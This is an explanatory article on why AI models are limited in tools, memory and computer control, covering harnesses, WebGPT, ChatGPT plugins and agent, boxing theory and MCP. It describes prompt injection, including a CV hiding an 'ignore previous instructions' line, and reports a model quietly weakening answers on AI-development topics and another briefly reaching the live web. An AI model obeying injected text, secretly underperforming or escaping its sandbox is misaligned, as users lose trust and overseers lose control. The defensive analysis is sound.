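# Hobbled AI Models: Limits on Tools, Memory and Computer Control, and How They Are Being Lifted

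## What does it mean to say that an AI model is hobbled?

An AI model is hobbled when something keeps it from using an ability it already has. People use the word mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It caught on in 2024, when developers were starting to turn those chatbots into systems that could read an inbox, edit files or operate a computer. Some hobbles are rules a company set on purpose, while others exist because nobody has yet written the software that would let the model use the ability.

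A language model can be limited in so many ways because all it does is take in text (and, in newer models, images) and put out text. A model asked to email a colleague can write a good email, but another program has to send it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its developer guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

### The parts around the model

An AI model by itself does less than the chatbot most people picture. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models, describes it in the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* as having no memory between calls and no loop, which means it answers one prompt and stops.

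Everything else comes from the harness, the software around the model. The harness sends the model text, receives its output, carries out any actions it requests and determines when to stop. It is usually "ordinary computer code" rather than AI, as the security writer Bruce Schneier puts it in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions given to the model, and "harness" only for the code that runs this loop. Hugging Face makes the same distinction but acknowledges that "harness" covers both in popular products. The broader sense is more useful here.

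A tool is an operation the harness offers the model, such as searching the web or running a command. The developer gives the model a description of the tool that includes its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. To use the tool, the model writes a short structured request containing the inputs. The harness runs the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Claude receives only the description and the result, never the code behind the tool.

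A system that repeats that cycle until a task is finished is an agent. Engineers often write this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including its own answer. In *Context windows*, Anthropic compares it to working memory. The model cannot use last week's conversation or a file that nobody has supplied unless the harness stores the text and adds it to the window.

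A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run code and change files without touching other systems. Its builder also has to decide what to keep out of it, such as login credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes storing these where code running in the sandbox cannot reach them, so that an attacker who tricks the model cannot steal them.

The usual trick is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well obey. David C explains that the model receives the recruiter's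 instructions and the candidate's text as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. If he is right, there will be a lasting reason to withhold some powers from models that are able to use them.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the word its current use in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is a forecast. It credits recent progress in AI to more computing power, to more efficient training algorithms, and to what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling": changes that release a model's latent ability without training a larger base model. (He offers rough numbers for the gains, though he calls this part the hardest to quantify.)

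His explanation starts with how people solve maths problems. If they had to answer instantly, with the first thing that came to mind, most would fail at all but the simplest problems. Most would do far better with a scratchpad on which to work step by step. Until shortly before he wrote, users were asking language models for instant answers. Then researchers found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning first, a technique they call chain of thought, made it much better at maths without any change to the model itself.

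To illustrate the lack of tools, he also compares the ChatGPT of 2024 to a person in an isolated box whom one could only text. Even a very clever person could do little work without being able to open a document, join a call or look anything up. Even with those abilities, the model would be like a bright new employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't read any of the company's files or met any of the team.

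Aschenbrenner listed the hobbles that he thought remained:

- Models had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, apart from a few narrow tools.
- They mostly did not think before answering, so that a request for an essay got the equivalent of a person's first stream of consciousness.
- They could hold short exchanges but could not go away for a day or a week and come back with a finished piece of work.
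- They were not personalized, and knew little about the user or the user's company.

The list describes products from mid-2024, and parts of it are out of date. Anthropic's tool guide now includes ready-made definitions for controlling a desktop, controlling a browser and managing memory, alongside routine items like editing a text file.

Nearly all the limitations on the list are unintentional. Aschenbrenner writes that models are hobbled "by default" and "in all sorts of dumb ways", and nobody had decided that chatbots should do maths without a scratchpad. He also calls models "artificially constrained" at one point, but in context he is describing unfinished engineering rather than deliberate restrictions.

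The item about long tasks fits Aschenbrenner's definition less well. If a hobbled model already has the ability, removing the hobble should take fairly little work. Yet he reports that models left to work for a long time went off course or got stuck, and he concedes in a footnote that they had little chance to learn otherwise, because the internet contains hardly any records of someone's complete train of thought over a month of work. He grants that fixing this would take a new kind of training, though in the main text he guesses that a small amount might be enough. Much of his forecast depends on that guess, because training a new skill into a model is a research problem, and it is hard to predict when a research problem will be solved. The training did go well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classes advanced coding agents as able to plan and carry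 out open-ended work given only a goal. But that success doesn't show that the earlier models already had the skill.

Other people use the word more broadly, to include limits that were chosen deliberately. The research firm Envisioning's glossary entry *Unhobbling* counts overly cautious fine-tuning (extra training that shapes a model's behaviour) and restricted access to tools among the constraints to remove. Schneier, without using the word, describes Anthropic's Fable as the "constrained version" of Mythos, a model that the company had kept from the general public because of its skill at breaking into software. A reader with Aschenbrenner's scratchpad example in mind could mistake Fable's constraints, which are a safety measure, for an oversight.

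### One email, four obstacles

People call an AI model "hobbled" in at least four situations: someone is withholding a power on purpose, the model lacks a skill, nobody has built the connection it needs, or a third party is refusing access. Strictly speaking, a missing skill isn't a hobble, because there is no ability to release, but people use the word for it anyway. In an example adapted from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a user asks a model to email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday. If no email goes out, any of the four situations could be the reason.

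A model may lack the skill to use a tool. To send an email, for example, it has to recognize that the user wants an action and not a draft, then produce something like send_email(to, body) with the right content in each slot, every time. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had fine-tuned to make such calls. Anthropic finds that Claude calls a tool more reliably when its training included that tool's exact format. The company that trains the model therefore normally has to fix the problem, although a clever harness can make up for some of the missing skill. Schneier cites a Prague company that matched some of Mythos's demonstrated hacking abilities with a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness.

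A model can also write a correct request that the harness can't carry out, because the harness has no send_email function or no login for the user's account. Nobody objects to the email, but a programmer has to add the missing piece. Larger versions of this problem occur in business software. Anthropic originally built its hosted agents on the assumption that whatever Claude was working on would be in the same computing environment as the harness. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. The engineers removed this obstacle by moving the harness out of that environment, which changed only the software around Claude.

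In other cases the function exists and works, but the developer has switched it off or set it to run only after the user clicks "approve". OpenAI recommended that kind of confirmation in the same 2023 announcement, for emails, online posts and purchases. Such limits guard against prompt injection. If an assistant can both read and send mail, an instruction hidden in a stranger's email might get it to forward the whole inbox. David C favours a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only the privileges that one would give that party. More training will not lift this kind of limit, because whoever set it has to decide that the risk has become acceptable.

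Permission also comes in degrees. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, compare an agent to an employee who can do a task but must still get approval first. They rate what a system can do on one five-step scale and what it may do on another, and the permission level can't exceed the capability level. At their second permission level, the agent would draft the email for a person to send. At the third, it would send the email after someone approves. The third level also lets an agent act without approval if the action can be undone or its harm contained, but that is not much help with an email, which is hard to take back. At the fourth, the agent would send messages on its own within limits people set in advance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue similarly in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. They describe one agent handling one request at five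 levels, keeping its abilities the same and changing only how involved the user is.

Finally, a model may have the skill, the connection and the permission, but the mail provider may still reject its login because it looks automated. The AI Downside's *'Cloudflare Stopped It'* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent tried to cancel a subscription and got stuck at Cloudflare, a service that screens out automated visitors for website owners. The article relies on a week of complaints from an internet forum and comes from a site devoted to AI's failings, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Neither the user nor the AI company can solve it alone. The website has to agree to let the agent in, unless someone finds a way around the block, which the website's owner may well regard as an attack.

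### Telling the limits apart

All four cases look the same to the user, because Anya gets no email in any of them. Sometimes even an expert cannot tell them apart from outside. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was incapable or held back. Anthropic changed course after an outcry, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

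Deliberate limits can also block uses that their makers never meant to block. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools blocked some users who tried to reverse-engineer devices and software, that is, to work out how a finished product functions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes an OpenAI engineer who called his company's blocks largely accidental and said that a fix was under way. OpenAI could correct this unintended effect while keeping the filter, which was deliberate.

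The kind of limit can also change as models improve. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they had the harness clear the window. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have this habit, and the engineers called the clearing "dead weight". They had also confined each agent to a single computing environment because earlier models could not manage several at once. Once models could, the single environment held them back. The limit had changed from a missing skill to a missing connection, which the engineers could find only by checking again.

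The same confusion affects how autonomy is measured. Most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on tests of its capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks. Such tests won't detect that a capable agent must ask permission at every step. They are also poor predictors of which limits will be lifted next, because better models make connections more worth building but can also strengthen the case for withholding powers. In October 2026, after one of its models briefly reached the live web, OpenAI restricted its most advanced systems to practising on a simulated internet, as Mehrotra (2026) reported in *OpenAI is locking its most advanced AI models offline*.

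## What were chatbots kept from doing, and why?

Philosophers were debating whether to confine AI systems long before useful chatbots existed. They had in mind a future machine much cleverer than its makers, and one obvious precaution was to let it do as little as possible. Some of that thinking appeared in OpenAI's early experiments with web access. Most of the limits that companies later put in their products had a more ordinary purpose, such as stopping a stranger's web page from accessing a user's email.

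### Oracles, boxes and tools

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They saw no strong reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, and they worried that a system far above it would have great power to steer the future towards goals its makers had got wrong. Limiting the system to answering questions might let people use its intelligence without giving it that power, but they found that even an oracle would be hard to control.

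An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still be dangerous, partly because people act on its answers. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises several problems that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions. It might also try to make the world simpler so that questions about it are easier to answer. Even an oracle that works as intended gives its owner a great deal of power, which the owner could abuse. Users can easily check the answers to some hard mathematical problems, but they can rarely check advice about running a company or a country as easily.

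Bostrom called the general approach capability control, meaning that developers limit what an AI can do. The alternative is motivation selection, in which they try to give it goals that suit people. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists four kinds of capability control:

- Boxing cuts down the contact between the AI and the outside world.
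- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals.
- Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires are tests, run without the AI's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses a set line.

Boxing and stunting both make an AI less useful. An AI in a completely sealed box can't help anyone, and an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to help. Boxing also restrains only the system in the box, so a less careful developer can still build an unboxed one.

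Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a friendlier version in 2011, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent could both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows the result to a person, whereas the agent takes the action itself. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he thought they could stop at the calculation, and he expected advanced AI to work this way by default.

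### Why tools become agents

Gwern doubts that people will settle for AI that only gives advice. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and a car that drove itself there would serve them better than good directions. A business that can replace advice with action will usually make more money by doing so.

A person who must approve every action also slows the system down. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. In general, if the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, the speed-up is at most 1/*h*. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an assistant takes nine minutes to prepare an order and its user takes one minute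 to approve it. Dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time, but it would save half if a better assistant could prepare the order in one minute.

Human checks can also lose their value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own errors, including slips of the mouse. The comparison is limited because a personal assistant's work often has no result as clear as winning a chess game. A user may be the only one who knows that an email should not go out.

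Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can decide what to look up, how long to think, which software to run and what to store in external memory should reason better than one that must work with whatever it receives. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose only to talk, and that it will do better whenever actions help. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The proof also leaves out the damage an agent might do along the way, since it compares only performance.

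*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of every available resource. The AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to use it to pursue the goal.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued instead that specialised tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but predicts constant pressure towards them and gives no date for the outcome. Today's developers already face this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book warning about superintelligence, says AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

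### WebGPT and the missing forms

In 2021, OpenAI had to decide how much web access to give a language model. It trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by looking things up online (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA also queried the web for facts, according to VentureBeat's *Language models that can search the web hold promise*.

WebGPT's browser worked entirely in text. At each step the harness gave the model a summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details. The model had to reply with one command from a short list, which let it search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, go back or finish. The harness ignored any other reply. Each step started with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the harness had put in the summary. When browsing ended,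 the model wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without extra training, because it had never seen the commands. The researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser to answer questions, most of them taken from a Reddit forum, and trained the model to imitate them. GPT-3 had lacked both a connection to the web and the skill to browse it, and OpenAI supplied both. Evaluators preferred the best model's answers, produced with a handful of commands, to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

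The deliberate restriction was that WebGPT's browser could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that edits a Wikipedia article to support its answer, then cites the article. Evaluators judged answers partly by whether the cited sources supported them. None of the human demonstrators would have taught the model to make such an edit. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that did this by chance would probably learn to repeat it.

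The researchers rated this risk as very low because the browser could only send searches and follow existing links. They acknowledged that a capable enough system might gain further privileges, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*, but judged WebGPT far less capable than that. OpenAI was slightly more cautious in its announcement, saying that even searches and clicks can have side effects and that it was working on internal safeguards.

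The WebGPT researchers, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warned that much more capable models could pose much more serious risks. They proposed requiring stronger evidence that web access is safe as models become more capable, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. Their warning is the clearest link between the older case for confinement and a working chatbot. Preventing WebGPT from filling in web forms was also a modest kind of confinement, since it kept the model from changing pages it might cite.

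WebGPT's developers paid less attention to what the web might do to the model. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, points out that WebGPT brought in outside text without cleaning it and had no defence against instructions that tried to hijack its goal. The WebGPT paper's discussion of live web access covers harm the model might cause through its own actions, but does not mention hostile pages. Within two years of that paper, hostile pages had become a central concern.

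### The plugins of March 2023

ChatGPT users got their first official tools on March 23, 2023, when OpenAI began a limited release of plugins. A plugin let ChatGPT call an outside service, such as a travel site or a grocery shop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) presents them as a remedy for two basic limits: the model had only the information in its training data, and it could only output text. The company ran two of the plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter.

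ChatGPT's browser could make only GET requests, the kind used to fetch a web page. Submitting a form usually takes a different kind of request, so ChatGPT could read a shop's website but could not place an order there. OpenAI said it excluded these "transactional" operations because they create more ways for security and safety to fail. It added that the restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them. For example, a hidden instruction might still get a model to leak a user's private text by opening a page on an attacker's site with that text added to the end of the web address.

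OpenAI also limited the browser to benefit website owners. The browser followed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a site that automated visitors should avoid. When a site disallowed access, the user might see a "click failed" message.

The code interpreter let ChatGPT write and run Python programs. Users could upload files and download the results, and programs could build on earlier ones in the same conversation. OpenAI ran the programs in a sandbox with no internet connection, because it did not want AI-written code to have unintended effects in the real world. It admitted that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". A user who wanted the model to analyse figures from the web had to download them and then upload them.

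Letting chatbots read private documents mostly required building a connection to them. OpenAI published the code for a retrieval plugin that could search a person's or company's files, notes and emails, but developers had to host it themselves and load the documents into a database. Because the plugin could only look things up, OpenAI saw the main risks as privacy and whether the developer had permission to share the material.

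Before releasing plugins, OpenAI had staff and outside testers attack the system, an exercise known as red-teaming. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent or spam emails. They also found ways to bypass safety restrictions and misuse information that ChatGPT sent to a plugin. OpenAI cited these findings as a reason for releasing plugins gradually. The announcement supports caution, but it doesn't show how large the danger was because it omits how often the attacks worked.

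### The Zapier objection

One of the first plugins came from Zapier, a service that automates work between other companies' apps. The next day, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), wrote that OpenAI had cut its code sandbox off from the internet to prevent real-world effects, yet had partnered with Zapier to let the model carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

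OpenAI gave a partial answer in its announcement, which described third-party plugins as "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". Code with an open internet connection can send any request to any server, but a plugin accepts only the requests its builder has defined. Each plugin came with a file describing what it could do, and users chose which ones to switch on. A company can review such a list and disable one plugin without affecting the others.

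That is a good reason to prefer plugins to an unrestricted connection, but a weaker reason to think that ChatGPT's reach was small. Few users will look through 50,000 actions before enabling a plugin, and the fraudulent emails in OpenAI's tests came through plugins. Someone replying to davidad gave a 40% chance that people would find a way to run code through Zapier within a couple of weeks.

Another reply asked what the plugin let developers do that they could not already do through the API, which lets other programs send requests to OpenAI's models. As OpenAI mentioned in its announcement, developers were already connecting the models to their own tools. The company's plugin restrictions therefore limited ordinary ChatGPT users much more than determined programmers. A third person objected that the model had no goals and so could never take over the world. If true, that would answer the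 fear behind oracle AI, but a scammer could still use a model without goals to send fraudulent emails.

### Claude without the web

Anthropic kept its chatbot off the web for longer. *Does Claude have access to the internet?*, a help page from that period, says that it does not and that Claude "is designed to be self-contained". Users could still paste in text from a website. The limit was deliberate, but the page gives no safety reason for it.

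Anthropic added web search for paying users in the United States on March 20, 2025, about two years after OpenAI announced its plugins. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, called the feature "sorely needed" because ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already had it and its absence from Claude was a big reason to keep using other models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just gave Claude a superpower* described it as one of users' most requested features. Digital Watch's *Web access comes to Anthropic Claude chatbot* inferred that Anthropic had changed its mind because of market pressure.

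Anthropic said it added search to make Claude more accurate and up to date. The view that competition played a role is an outsider's interpretation, but it is plausible and fits Gwern's prediction well, since customers noticed that a rival's chatbot could do more and the more restricted product caught up.

### What OpenAI held back from ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could work through a task on its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products: Operator, which clicked and typed on websites, and deep research, which wrote long reports. The agent could also run commands in a terminal and read from accounts such as Gmail through connectors.

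According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, this combination called for new limits because prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier products. The agent had more tools available at once, and could read private data with one and leak it with another.

OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not use an injected instruction to extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user. The company had also trained the model to resist such instructions, but the training was not enough to rely on. In one set of tests, the model on its own resisted 67% of attackers' attempts to make the agent fetch sensitive data.

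The terminal had a restricted internet connection, also as a defence against injection. It could make GET requests to download images, certain datasets (such as official government data) and related information. OpenAI had called the offline sandbox an initial tradeoff, but more than two years later it had opened the connection only slightly.

OpenAI required users to supervise the agent on sensitive sites, such as an email or bank account they had logged in to. Under this requirement, called Watch Mode, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Once triggered, the requirement lasted for the rest of the task. The system card gives three reasons for it: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and users who ask for something harmful. Having to watch the agent took away much of the convenience of delegating work to it.

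Other restrictions dealt mainly with mistakes. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before taking actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, because it might, for instance, buy the wrong product. Connectors could fetch information but not change anything. To act on a site that needed a login, the agent had to wait for the user to take over its browser and sign in. OpenAI said it did not record what the user typed while in control, reasoning that the model did not need passwords and that it was safer if the model never saw them.

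OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse all bank transfers, reasoning that some financial activities have especially serious consequences. It trained the agent to refuse gambling and purchases of regulated goods as well. These refusals depended on the model's behaviour, unlike the memory restriction, which cut off the agent's access to stored information.

The system card says OpenAI might revisit the memory, terminal and Watch Mode restrictions. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent record of the product, notes that memory was off at launch but elsewhere lists access to chat history and stored memories. It does not make clear whether that access extends to agent mode.

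Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, shows how a company can come to lift such limits. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by the time of writing, that level of access was routine. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the models' abilities and access. The main reason to grant access despite this is that going without agents means giving up more once they can do the work of a person or a team.

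The WebGPT researchers wanted the burden of proof to rise with capability. Anthropic's reasoning is compatible with that, but it adds a reason to grant access, because restricting a more capable model also forgoes more benefit. A company that reasons this way and overestimates how far the chance of failure has fallen will grant dangerous access when that access is most valuable.

### Which limits were deliberate

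At first, chatbots lacked most of the powers below because nobody had built the necessary connections. Developers added deliberate limits as they built those connections, and the limits were usually stricter for acting than for reading. The table covers OpenAI's products unless it names another company.

| Power | Missing skill, missing connection or deliberate limit? | Reason given for the limit | How the power arrived |
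|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Missing skill and connection at first. Later, OpenAI deliberately left out forms, and Anthropic deliberately kept Claude offline. | OpenAI: forms open up more security and safety problems. Anthropic: Claude was "self-contained". | WebGPT prototype, December 2021; ChatGPT browsing plugin, March 2023; Claude web search, March 2025. ChatGPT agent could act on websites from July 2025, after the separate product Operator. |
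| Code execution | Missing connection at first, then a deliberate ban on internet access. | OpenAI: AI-written code might have unintended effects. | Offline Python sandbox, March 2023; terminal with limited downloads, July 2025. |
| Files | Mainly a missing connection. | OpenAI: privacy and permission to share the data. | File uploads and a self-hosted retrieval plugin, March 2023. |
| Email | Missing connection for reading; deliberate limits on sending. | OpenAI: fraud and spam. OpenAI, later: prompt injection and mistakes. | Reading through the retrieval plugin, March 2023; sending under supervision in ChatGPT agent, July 2025. |
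| Payments | Deliberate limit. | OpenAI: the agent might buy the wrong thing, and account transfers carry higher stakes. | Purchases with the user's confirmation in ChatGPT agent, July 2025. The agent refused bank transfers. |
| Memory | Missing connection in WebGPT, which kept only a summary between steps; deliberate limit in ChatGPT agent. | OpenAI: prompt injection could extract stored information. | ChatGPT already had memory by July 2025, but OpenAI launched the agent without it. |
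| Phone | Missing connection. ChatGPT agent worked on a hosted computer, away from the user's own devices. | None. | Not part of the July 2025 launch. The phone app only notified users when the agent had finished. |

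## How do models use other software, and what did the Model Context Protocol change?

A language model can only write requests for the harness to carry out, so someone has to connect the harness to each service the model uses. Developers were already doing this for search engines, calendars and databases in 2023, but they usually had to build each connection separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for these connections. An email service that supports MCP can work with any AI application that also supports it.

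MCP deals with only the missing connection, one of the four reasons an email to Anya might not go out. It does not make a model better at choosing tools, and it leaves most permission decisions to the people who build and use the applications.

### Answering an email, step by step

Suppose Anya has replied to the invitation to coffee, and the user asks an assistant to find her reply and accept the time she suggests. The harness has two tools for the user's mailbox, search_email and send_reply. The messages below are made up and use a simplified version of MCP's format. Other systems format the text differently but exchange much the same information.

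The harness starts by giving the model a description of each tool, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "search_email",
  "description": "Search the user's inbox. Returns matching messages and their IDs.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
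  }
}
```

The last part lists the arguments, or inputs, that the tool accepts. This tool needs one piece of text, called "query". The description of send_reply has the same layout, but that tool needs a message ID and the body of the reply.

The model reads these descriptions together with the user's request. Instead of an answer, it writes:

```json
{ "name": "search_email", "arguments": { "query": "Anya coffee" } }
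```

Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the model's context:

```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "1 message. ID m-482, from anya@example.com: Friday at 10?"
  }],
  "isError": false
}
```

The model now runs a second time. It has the ID it needs, so it writes another request:

```json
{
  "name": "send_reply",
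  "arguments": { "message_id": "m-482", "body": "Friday at 10 is perfect!" }
}
```

The harness sends the email and returns a short confirmation. On its third run, the model writes a sentence telling the user that coffee is on for Friday at 10. Finding no tool request, the harness shows the sentence to the user and stops. A longer task may need hundreds of rounds, but each works the same way.

If the model had put Anya's address where the message ID belonged, the send would have failed. *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification on these messages, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A wrong argument should produce a normal result, marked as an error, with an explanation such as "no message has this ID". The harness should pass this result to the model, because the model can often correct the request and try again. A request for a tool that does not exist produces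 a different error, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

The harness can also block an action the model has requested, such as sending the email, before it happens. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. They also recommend that applications show the user the call's arguments before running it, because the user may notice that it would send out private data.

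### From a thousand links to 110

Before MCP, a programmer who had built email tools for one assistant could rarely reuse them in another. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, quotes Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python software, as recalling that developers had to write all of an agent's tools from scratch each time. Anthropic made the same complaint about data sources when it launched MCP.

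Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services could take up to 1,000 custom links (10 × 100). With a shared standard, each application and each service implements it once, for 110 implementations in total. Adding an eleventh application then takes one more implementation instead of up to 100 new links.

A thousand is the upper limit, because not every application needs every service. The 110 implementations also take work, since someone still has to write code that translates between MCP and the service's own API, choose which operations to offer, and describe them clearly enough for a model to pick the right one. Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian told Olvera that MCP was necessary only because the industry had never managed to standardise APIs.

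Makers of code editors had already solved a similar problem. Their Language Server Protocol lets many editors share the same support for a programming language, and MCP's designers took some inspiration from it.

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins were another forerunner. When OpenAI announced them, it expected open standards to emerge for describing applications to AI and was working on an early attempt at one. Each plugin came with a manifest, a file that gave the plugin's name, a description written for the model and the sign-in method. The manifest also pointed to a machine-readable description of the service's API. ChatGPT placed the descriptions of enabled plugins in the model's context, much as the harness did with search_email.

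A plugin manifest described a web service that already had its own API. MCP also standardizes the messages between the application and the service, so an application can list and call every service's tools in the same way. It works with programs on the user's own computer too, and was first used that way.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In their 2026 architecture guide, the Model Context Protocol maintainers divide the work among three pieces of software:

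- The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It contains the harness.
- A server is a program that offers tools or data from one source, such as a mailbox.
- A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. A host connected to five servers runs five clients.

When the model writes a tool request, the host works out which server offers that tool and sends the request there.

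Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are operations that the model can request, such as send_reply. Resources are data for the host to put in the model's context, such as a file or a list of mail folders. Prompts are reusable templates, such as one a mail server might supply for sorting the morning's messages.

A local server runs on the user's computer. The host starts it and exchanges text with it without using a network. A remote server usually runs on the service provider's machines, and the client reaches it over the web.

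In the protocol's first week, only local servers worked, though the first specification already described how remote connections would work. Willison (2024) reported in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that users had to edit a configuration file by hand to add a server, which he called "pretty clunky". His favourite of the 13 example servers let Claude create tables in a database on his computer and run queries on them.

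The host normally combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding each server's name to its tool. Long lists cause a bigger problem. In an August 2026 roadmap post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers note that a server with a hundred tools fills part of the context window before the user asks anything, and that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. They are working on "progressive discovery", in which a server first offers a few tools and reveals more as the conversation becomes more specific.

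### Signing in to a remote server

A mail server has to know whose mailbox to open. Remote MCP servers that require sign-in use OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's account without learning the password. Ayesha Dissanayaka, an architect at the software company WSO2, walks through the process in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026). Applied to the mailbox, it goes roughly like this:

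1. The client sends a request with no credentials. The mail server refuses it and points to a document that names the sign-in service it trusts.
2. The client looks up that sign-in service and identifies itself.
3. The user signs in through a browser and approves certain permissions, known as scopes, such as reading mail.
4. The sign-in service issues an access token, a string of characters that proves the user's approval and should expire soon. The client has to name the server it wants to use, and the token is valid only there.
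5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the mail server checks it each time.

If the user has approved only reading, the first attempt to send an email fails. The server's refusal names the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user to approve it. The mail server must never pass the token to another service, because anyone who controlled that service could use the token to act as the user.

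Dissanayaka also points out that the user consents once, but the agent may make its hundredth request much later, in a situation the user never pictured. OAuth can establish that the user's permission is valid, but not that the agent should be making the request.

### The specification of July 2026

The maintainers released MCP's largest revision so far on July 28, 2026, mainly to make remote servers easier to run at scale. Under the previous version, a client opened each connection with an introductory exchange and received a session number that it had to include in every later request. Large services run many copies of the same server and spread requests among them, but only the copy that started a session had its details. Google (2026), which led the effort to remove sessions, describes requests failing with a "session not found" error when they reached a different copy.

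Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, so any copy can answer. Here is the request to send Anya's reply, adapted from Google's sample:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_reply
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
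  "params": {
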